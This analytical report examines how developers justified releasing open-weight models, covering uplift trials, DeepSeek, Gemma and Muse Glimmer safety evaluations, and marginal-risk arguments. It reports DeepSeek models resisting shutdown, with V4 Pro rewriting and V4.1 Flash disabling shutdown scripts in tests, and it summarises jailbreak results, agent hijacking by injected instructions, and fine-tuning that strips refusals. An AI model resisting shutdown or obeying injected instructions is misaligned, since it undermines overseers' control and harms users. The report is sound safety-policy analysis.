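Planning an attack on paper is also much easier than doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues later measured the laboratory part in a trial outside Meta, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design.

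Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Together, their tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

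Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference that was far from significant. The model group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed significance. It also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

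So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a meaningful effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise completion to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

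The participants used hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Someone who downloaded a model would also remove its refusal training, which these models may have kept. None of the models in the trial was open-weight or fine-tuned for the work.

The trial does give some support to Meta's argument about low capability. Most of the models it used were about a year newer than Llama 3.1, and novices with almost unrestricted access to them still struggled. The novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Novices using a copy of Llama 3.1 without refusals would have the same difficulty. The trial therefore makes it less likely that Meta's planning study missed an enormous danger from novices.

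The evidence is weaker for copies that someone has trained to be better at biology. The language models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and specialised training could reduce these errors. Hong and colleagues pointed to newer biology systems that already make fewer of them, and warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants were also novices who had received four hours of instruction in using language models. A skilled biologist with an altered model might notice its mistakes and ask better questions.

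The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. If open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, as Mozilla estimated, open models caught up with those in the trial by around the end of 2025.

### The 2025 framework and Llama 4

In February 2025 Meta turned its uplift argument into a general rule for releases. Its Frontier AI Framework covered the company's most advanced future models and two kinds of catastrophe, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. For each, Meta (2025) described threat scenarios, such as small groups with low or moderate skills reliably carrying out complex laboratory work. Meta would rate a model by how much it helped someone carry out these scenarios.

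| Rating | What the model would do | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Meta may release it |
| High | Give significant uplift, but not enough to enable a scenario | Meta does not release it unless mitigations reduce the risk |
| Critical | Uniquely enable a scenario, in a way Meta cannot mitigate | Meta stops development |

"Uniquely enable" means the scenario would not happen without this particular model. Meta gave no number for "significant uplift" because it considered the science of evaluation too immature, and it left the final judgement to senior managers. The framework also defined uplift against a more demanding baseline than the Llama 3.1 studies, in which the control groups had the internet. Under the framework, a control group may also have existing AI models, so the comparison is partly a test of marginal risk.

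The framework did address changes after release. Meta promised that the version it tested would account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. Scaffolding is software that lets a model plan and carry out a task with many steps. Meta would also consider whether an attacker could afford the necessary computing power, and whether a model could help automate AI research, which might make later improvements easier.

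These commitments go well beyond refusal testing, but they are much clearer about added tools than about retraining. Meta promises to assess how a model's "capabilities might be enhanced", which could include fine-tuning by an attacker, but the framework lists fine-tuning by name only as a safeguard that Meta applies itself. A developer could follow the wording on tools without training a copy to be harmful. The commitments also refer to the current ecosystem, which is a weakness because the weights will be in circulation for years. Meta listed better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for future research.

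In his commentary *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the threshold for cyberattacks seemed very high and that the proposed mitigations were "not promising". The mitigations Meta gave as examples were fine-tuning, misuse filters, screening users by sanctions list or location, and releasing a model in stages. His criticism is especially strong for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can get round the first three, though staged release can give defenders time to prepare before the weights are public. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticised the company for considering only misuse by people. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* later added loss of control over AI to the risks covered.

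Llama 4 came out two months after the 2025 framework. Meta made developers responsible for safety testing, according to *Llama 4 Model Card* by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. In passages of the model card that ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta wrote that Llama 4 was "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should add protections such as Llama Guard. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes the new Llama Guard 4, which was again a separate model, with 12 billion parameters, and could check images as well as text.

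Meta described its red teaming of Llama 4 as a search for risks through adversarial prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. According to the passage ConductAtlas quotes, Meta gave extra attention to weapons of mass destruction, child safety and cyberattacks. Two of these areas match the framework's domains, but that is weak evidence that Meta applied the framework, because it had already studied the same two dangers for Llama 3.1, before the framework existed. If Meta did apply the framework, its decision to publish the weights implies a moderate rating. To check whether that rating holds for modified copies, an outsider would need to know which threat scenarios Meta tested, and whether the version it tested still refused harmful requests or had been trained to be more dangerous.

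## DeepSeek's releases and the tests others ran on them

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had no safety section, unlike Meta's papers for Llama 2 and Llama 3. DeepSeek added one only when the paper went through peer review. The US government and several safety groups have since tested DeepSeek's models. Nearly all of these tests used the models as released, so readers have to infer what the results mean for modified copies.

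### What came with R1

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. The original table of contents of *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) covers the training method, test results, unsuccessful attempts and future work, but has no entry for safety, misuse or the effects of publishing weights.

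DeepSeek's R1 release had eight models, including an experimental one called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only two kinds of reward, one for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and one for putting its reasoning in the right format. Neither reward taught it to refuse anything, though it may have picked up a few refusals from its original training data, which included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Someone who wanted a strong reasoning model could therefore download one that had no refusal training, as was already true of Llama 2's base models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and R1-Zero scored 71.0%. R1-Zero's main drawbacks were that its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

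DeepSeek also chose to release six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning other companies' models, Qwen and Llama, on reasoning data generated by R1. This process is called distillation. One of the six, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 and beat QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model more than four times its size. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can add ability as well as change behaviour, at least in mathematics, where answers are easy to check and R1 could supply plenty of examples. Someone who wanted to do the same for a dangerous skill would need a similar source of reliable examples.

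### The safety report in *Nature*

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called this "a very welcome precedent". DeepSeek added clarifications about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments.

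By then R1's weights had been public for eight months. DeepSeek took many of its comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after the release, so those comparisons can't have informed its decision to release the weights. It may have tested R1 privately before the release.

In the revised text, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". They also wrote that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning could make those plans more workable. This concern about uplift applies to a retrained copy at least as much as to a jailbroken one. DeepSeek's safety report, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), measures how often the models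 gave unsafe answers, but it does not test a retrained version or measure how much R1 would help someone carry out an attack.

DeepSeek reported most results with and without the external filter used on its own service, which it calls a risk control system. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a list of eleven rules, and V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then retract the answer. V3 never reviews a harmful request that avoids every listed keyword. The rules are mostly general content moderation. One covers weapons, drugs and hacking, while others forbid profanity and predictions of stock market crashes.

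To test the models, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. The categories included cybercrime, gambling, religious discrimination and family ethics, but none was specifically for biological or chemical weapons. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and ran the test again.

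| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

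DeepSeek concluded that R1's inherent safety was "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison is fair for the plain questions and for a version of the test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% for safety without the filter and GPT-4o scored 75.2%, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often. The filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly because the service rejected 87.3% of those prompts.

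The comparison slightly favours the closed models, because their scores include the effect of any external filters their developers use. It is the right comparison for a business choosing between a hosted model and its own copy of R1, but it is less useful for working out how well refusal training alone holds up.

DeepSeek's commentary is also more favourable than its results in places. It wrote that R1 handled questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions with the filter, but to 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

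R1 also did worse than the other models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Without the filter, it scored 58.0% for safety when DeepSeek hid its written reasoning and 35.0% when the reasoning was visible. DeepSeek blamed questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. That may explain much of the gap, and reproducing lyrics is much less serious than helping someone make explosives. But anyone running the weights can read the reasoning, so the lower score is more relevant to a downloaded copy.

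V3 and R1 started from the same base model, but under jailbreaks R1 was more than twice as likely as V3 to give an unsafe answer. The difference therefore came from the later training, or from the long reasoning that this training produced. DeepSeek wasn't trying to make R1 less safe, so a company that trains V3 further for its own purposes might also make it less safe without meaning to.

DeepSeek's main advice to developers was to add a filter like its own. Developers could rebuild most of that filter because DeepSeek published the V3 weights and the instructions it gives V3 for reviewing answers. As with Llama Guard, the filter helps only if the developer wants to prevent misuse. DeepSeek acknowledged that open models face more severe jailbreak problems because local copies run without a filter.

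An AI governance researcher who published a critique of the *Nature* article recommended independent auditing and a multidisciplinary ethics review, as summarised in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. An audit would have been especially useful for the safety report, because DeepSeek wrote the questions, chose the judge and interpreted the scores.

### Retrained copies of R1

Others had shown that retraining could change R1's behaviour before DeepSeek acknowledged the problem. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China, which the original tended to evade. Perplexity reported that the new model did about as well as the original on reasoning tests.

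DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid certain topics. Perplexity, with no access to DeepSeek's training data or staff, removed that behaviour within weeks and published the result. The project had nothing to do with weapons, and Perplexity graded its own work, but the example is still useful because the method is general. Avoiding a political topic and refusing to help with a bomb are both learned behaviours, so it would be surprising if only the first were easy to train away.

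In *Illusory Safety* (2025), the safety research group FAR.AI found that fine-tuning could make the latest models from DeepSeek and its American competitors comply with harmful requests.

Both projects concern removed refusals, so neither can settle how useful a retrained R1 would be to an attacker.

### The US government's evaluations

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025).

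CAISI tested two kinds of security, one of which was resistance to jailbreaking. It sent the models openly malicious requests along with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's own figure for R1 without the filter was similar to CAISI's for R1-0528, although the two tests used different prompts and different versions of the model.

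To test for agent hijacking, CAISI set the models up as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's request. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

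The agent hijacking result matters to a company deciding whether to build on DeepSeek's models, because a hijacked agent harms the person using it. It has little bearing on deliberate misuse, where the user is the attacker. The jailbreaking result is more relevant there, but an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away. The same is true of gpt-oss, the one American model in the evaluation with public weights.

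CAISI's tests of ability are more relevant to modified copies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, took the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". For misuse, though, the same result is mildly reassuring, because a weaker model is less useful to an attacker once its refusals are gone. The reassurance is limited because CAISI did not also train a copy of V3.1 for cyberattacks to see how much of the gap would close.

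NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

In May 2026 CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released in April. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far and estimated it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5. If CAISI is right, someone who strips the refusals from V4 Pro gets a model about as capable as GPT-5, without the monitoring that OpenAI applies to the hosted version.

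Critics questioned how CAISI reached its estimate. Two of its nine benchmarks were private, so outsiders could not reproduce the result, and the gap was widest on those two, according to takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language account of the dispute. On one of the private tests, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro about 32%. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 91%. The Decoder suggested CAISI probably has a political agenda. It pointed to an independent index on which the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same, while CAISI found it widening.

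The objection to private tests is reasonable, but developers can't train on private questions, whereas V4 Pro's high scores on the public tests may partly reflect familiarity with the material. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the private questions. This uncertainty matters a lot for misuse, because hacking is one of the abilities that would make a modified copy dangerous. V4 Pro could be close to the best models at hacking or less than half as good, depending on how far one trusts CAISI's test.

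### Tests of V4 by safety groups

DeepSeek later commissioned Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the August 2026 version of V4 Pro for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and had no say in the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

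Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open models in all five areas. The comparison included the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, so the finding would support a marginal-risk argument for V4 Pro.

The findings on absolute risk are more concerning. V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thought the model might help users troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. It could also help them find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia warned that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky once deployed, especially if it is open and has no external guardrails.

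V4 Pro's safeguards were weak against jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. In Concordia's tests, these attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) reports that FAR.AI had also called the built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas after an earlier stress test.

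Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, which let it compare the model with and without guardrails but couldn't show what happens when someone changes the weights. Concordia could have downloaded V4 Pro and retrained it, as anyone can. Its claim that V4 Pro is less capable than other open models therefore applies only to the original versions. If V4 Pro improved more than GLM or Kimi after the same training in biology, the ranking could change.

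The model's behaviour also depended heavily on how people deployed it. Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% when guardrails were on. Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, found a similar pattern in V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released in October 2026. When warned of an upcoming shutdown, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

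Both groups noticed signs that the models recognised they were in a test, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. But the large effect of a single instruction still matters for companies that build on these weights, because they write the instructions. A company might leave that instruction out without realising how much it affects the model's behaviour, or fine-tune the model on its own tasks until the instruction works less well. Fangcun used the public API, so it didn't test whether the instruction still works after fine-tuning.

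Concordia AI published its assessment in November 2026, more than three months after the date of the version it tested. Stan notes that Tencent, another Chinese developer, had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release. For an open-weight model, testing before release is much more useful than testing afterward, because the developer can't recall the model.

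## Gemma, Muse Glimmer and the comparison with models already available

Google, with the first Gemma, and Meta, with Muse Glimmer, argued that a new model adds little danger if people can already get similar or stronger ones. Concordia AI later gave DeepSeek the basis for the same argument when it ranked V4 Pro below other open models.

The argument suits open weights because it does not depend on the model's refusals. Someone who can strip the refusals from a strong public model gains nothing by stripping them from a weaker one. But the developer has to assume that the attacker can get and run the stronger model, and that the stronger model would still be more capable if both had the same harmful training.

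### The first Gemma

Google released Gemma in February 2024 in two sizes, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. In *Gemma* (2024), the paper that accompanied the weights, Google admitted that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent", even though its terms of use prohibited this. Google also said it emphasized safety because the release was irreversible.

Google justified releasing Gemma by arguing that larger systems were already accessible, so Gemma would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". It judged that the benefits to researchers and developers outweighed the risks.

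This was plausible for a model of that size. Gemma 7B scored 64.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while Google's Gemini Ultra had passed the human expert level of 89.8%. But people could use Gemini Ultra only through Google's service, where Google could filter requests. *Gemma* notes that providers can use filters to reduce some risks when a model is served through an API, and that Gemma lacked this defence. A stronger hosted model is therefore a poor substitute for a weaker downloadable one if an attacker mainly wants to avoid the filters or retrain the model.

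A comparison with other open models would have been more informative, and the results there were mixed. Gemma 7B was only slightly ahead of Mistral 7B on MMLU, but it scored 24.3% on a hard mathematics test on which Mistral scored 12.7%. For someone limited to a small model, Gemma was a real improvement in some skills. Llama 2's licence, which was meant to protect Meta's business, made it harder for Google to measure marginal risk. Google wrote that the licence prevented it from running its own tests on Llama 2, so it reused published scores and left that model out of the safety comparison.

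Google's published safety tests included toxic language, social bias and truthfulness. Human raters compared Gemma 7B with Mistral's model on about 400 safety prompts, preferring Gemma's answer 51.5% of the time and Mistral's 24.6%, and rating the rest as ties. These results are for the versions that Google had tuned for safety, but it also published the base models. Gemma's model card lists tests for dangerous capabilities, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the paper gives no results from them and describes no attempt to fine-tune Gemma for harm. In the paper, Google cited the abilities of larger systems already available as the basis for its claim of a negligible effect.

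Google acknowledged that there was no established framework for evaluating the harms of open models. It wrote that it might use extended testing, staggered releases or other forms of access as models improved.

### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4

Google's papers on the next two generations did include results on dangerous abilities. For *Gemma 2* (2024), Google gave the models multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and rated their knowledge as low. It also ran hacking challenges on the 27-billion-parameter version.

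Google repeated the knowledge test for Gemma 3 because the new models were better at science. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using an internal set of questions for biological, radiological and nuclear risks and another research group's method for chemical hazards. Google again rated the models' knowledge as low. This rating is a claim about absolute risk, so it does not depend on which other models exist.

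If the tested model answered the questions instead of refusing, a copy with its refusals removed should also lack the knowledge. The result is much less informative about a copy trained on biology papers, because that training is meant to supply the missing knowledge. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, an ability that might help a novice more than textbook facts.

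Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026, was far more capable than Gemma 3. Its 31-billion-parameter version scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3. On competitive programming problems, its rating was 2150, compared with 110 for the older model. Google had cited better science scores as a reason to test Gemma 3 for dangerous knowledge, and that reason applied much more strongly to Gemma 4.

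Even so, Google published less about dangerous abilities than it had for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the models produced prohibited content, such as sexual material, hate speech, or instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. All sizes produced "minimal policy violations". The report gives no results for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and none for a modified version.

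Google ran these tests without safety filters, as a downloader could, but almost certainly with the models' refusal training still in place.

Google also wrote that Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as its hosted Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported results against Google's critical capability levels, the thresholds in its safety framework at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. It did not reach the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Google found that its accurate technical answers could lower barriers at several stages for attackers with few resources. If Google ran the same tests on Gemma 4, it has results that would help outsiders judge the release. Publishing them would matter more for Gemma than for Gemini, because Google can add safeguards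 to Gemini after release but can't add them to downloaded copies of Gemma.

By then, Google had said it would share Gemma models only when it was confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". It also promised to monitor how people use Gemma, though it can monitor only the derivatives they publish.

A comparison with existing models would still have given Google some support. On Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026, and the best open model, GLM 5.1, had 1475. By the usual formula for these ratings, people would prefer Gemma's answer about 47% of the time. Stronger open models were therefore available, at least for ordinary questions. But GLM 5.1 has 744 billion parameters, while a compressed Gemma 4 31B takes up about 19 GB, so it fits on a high-end graphics card for a home computer. Many more people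 can therefore run and alter Gemma, which the ratings don't reflect.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta stated the argument most openly for Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code. Before release, it tested the model in the areas covered by its Frontier AI Framework and checked for signs of misaligned behaviour. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta concluded that the model posed no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem" and said it was releasing the weights for that reason.

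Meta made a longer version of the argument in August 2026 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it distilled from Muse Spark. According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Glimmer was outside the company's definition of "Frontier AI" because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's framework therefore did not require an assessment, but Meta did one "as a matter of prudence". It rated Glimmer moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, in cybersecurity, and in loss of human control.

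Meta inferred the last two ratings from those of Muse Spark, which had already been rated moderate or lower in both areas. Because Glimmer was broadly weaker, Meta gave it the same rating. This reasoning is sound for Glimmer as released, as long as "broadly weaker" includes the skills that matter for an attack, but it is less convincing for modified copies. DeepSeek had shown with its distilled versions of R1 that a small model with the right training can beat one more than four times its size at mathematics. An attacker could retrain Glimmer for hacking but could not retrain Muse Spark, whose weights Meta had kept private, citing safety, at the time of Glimmer's release.

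The cybersecurity inference also covers an area where Glimmer is strong. Meta built the model for agents that use tools and write software, and hacking draws on many of the same skills. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, Glimmer scored 51.2%, compared with 36.9% for Gemma 4 31B. A direct test of hacking would have been more valuable than another test of general knowledge, and Meta could have run it before and after training a copy of the model to hack.

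Meta tested biology and chemistry directly and compared the results with those of three open models. Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 are about the same size as Glimmer, and Kimi K3 is a larger Chinese model.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
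| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP (hazardous chemistry) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was about as capable as models of its size and weaker than larger open models, and was therefore unlikely to "materially enable new threats". The scores support this ranking, with Kimi K3 ahead on all six tests, by 11 points on VCT but by less than two on ProtocolQA.

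The ranking by size is less clear. Meta published no margins of error with these scores. If a test has 300 questions, a score of about 40% has a margin of error of roughly 5.5 points either way from chance alone, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of nearly 8. Glimmer's 11-point deficit to Kimi K3 on VCT would exceed that margin, but its 6.5-point deficit to Gemma 4 would not.

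Meta also ran separate tests on the obstacles that would otherwise limit a real attacker, and again rated the result as moderate or lower. It published no scores for these tests in the model card and referred readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for the method. These tests could matter more than the benchmarks, since a model that knows a lot of biology may still not help with the hardest step. They also address absolute risk, which a comparison with Kimi K3 can't do.

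In the model card, Meta did not report testing a retrained version of Glimmer or specify whether the model in the biology tests still had its refusals. Glimmer's training included a stage that rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests and penalised violations of Meta's policies. If this led Glimmer to decline some of the biology questions, its scores would understate the ability of a copy that answers everything, and the gap between that copy and Kimi K3 would be smaller than the scores suggest.

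Compression was the only modification Meta measured. Storing the weights at about four bits each lowered average scores on 15 common benchmarks by 0.2% or 1.0%, depending on the version. Meta was testing usefulness, but the result is also relevant to misuse, because someone with a 24 GB graphics card can run a copy with nearly all of the original's ability. An earlier model in the Kimi series, K2.6, has a trillion parameters and would need about 500 GB at the same precision. An attacker who can't run such a large model gains more from Glimmer than the table implies.

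Meta published Muse Glimmer's full-precision weights for "fine-tuning and research", so retraining was an intended use from the first day. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) included worked examples and hardware requirements. One Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory is enough for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Training all the weights on examples takes eight such chips, and Hugging Face warned that eight is usually too few to do the same with reinforcement learning.

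Many companies and universities can meet these requirements, and many individuals can afford to rent one chip for a few days. The requirements are tiny for Meta. Collecting suitable training data and having specialists check the results would have cost more, but Meta could afford to train a copy of Glimmer for biology or hacking and repeat the tests in the table. For a fair comparison, it would also have to give the other models the same training, which would be manageable for Gemma and Qwen but harder for Kimi K3 because of its size.

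### How to measure a marginal risk

Google's 2024 claim and Meta's 2026 table are both marginal-risk arguments, but Meta offered far more evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a standard for such evidence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
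3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For phishing, for example, an analyst would start with the scams people already write without AI and the spam filters that already catch many of them. Beyond showing that an open model can write a convincing email, the analyst would need to find out whether better emails lead to more successful attacks, or whether attackers struggle more with getting past filters and moving stolen money. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to published research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found the evidence too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models.

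The framework is a good corrective to alarming demonstrations, such as Tristan Harris's account of the answer his team got from an altered Llama 2. It would also show the gaps in Meta's case for Glimmer. Meta covered part of the fourth step by comparing test scores, but the sixth would require it to state its assumption that the ranking would stay the same after retraining.

One objection is that people can easily mistake weak evidence of added risk for evidence that the added risk is low. Meta's hacking study of Llama 3.1 found no significant uplift but could not rule out a large one. If critics have to prove added risk before a developer takes it seriously, poor studies favour release. Kapoor and colleagues' own finding supports neither side, since weak research leaves the size of the risk unknown. Another objection is that an analyst who applies the framework to one model at a time takes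 the existing risk as given, even if earlier releases created much of it.

NTIA adopted marginal risk for a different purpose in July 2024. It had to advise the president on whether the government should restrict open weights, and it wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with similar risks and benefits.

That purpose explains why its definition of marginal risk excludes the risk from weights already released. A ban on future releases doesn't affect copies people already have, so the government should ask what the ban would prevent. NTIA noted that this exclusion matters most for policies that restrict weights. A developer deciding whether to publish a model faces a different question, because it is responsible for what it releases even if a law against the release would achieve little.

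The definition of marginal risk excludes dangers that open and closed models pose equally, though NTIA wrote that these need managing too. Its report also focused on models with at least 10 billion parameters, which would exclude the first Gemma and the smallest versions of Gemma 4. NTIA recognised that smaller models might catch up, and in Google's tests the smallest Gemma 4, with about 5 billion parameters in total, roughly matched the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from a year earlier.

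In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds and be ready to act on them. It also warned that even with perfect predictions of a model's performance, its marginal risk would be extremely difficult to quantify.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts agree that a score of 80 would make a model too dangerous to publish. Developers then release a series of models, each scoring 4 points higher than the last.

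| Release | Score | Gain over the best open model | Gain over the starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 68 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 72 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 76 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 80 | 4 | 20 |

The fifth release reaches the danger line, yet its developer can truthfully report that the model adds only 4 points, as every earlier developer did. If each release came from a different company, each company contributed only a fifth of the increase.

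This problem comes from updating the baseline after each release. A developer could instead keep comparing new models with the best open model as of a fixed date. If the limit were 10 points above that model, the second release would pass and the third would not. The date and the limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the rule would work even if experts could not agree on what level of capability is dangerous. If they can agree, developers can use that level as the limit, as Meta's framework does in principle with its ratings.

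The strongest defence of the marginal argument is that one developer's restraint may achieve little. If the third developer withholds its model and a competitor publishes an equally capable one a month later, the delay is only a month, and the developer loses users and influence over how people build on open models. This is a serious concern for a single developer, but every developer in the series can make the same point. The defence therefore explains why they reach 80 without showing that reaching it is safe. To avoid reaching it, they would need a shared limit, or a government that enforces one.

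Meta compared Glimmer with Kimi K3, which a competitor had chosen to publish, so its baseline depended on another company's decision. Two months later Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. Other developers can now use that model as their own baseline.

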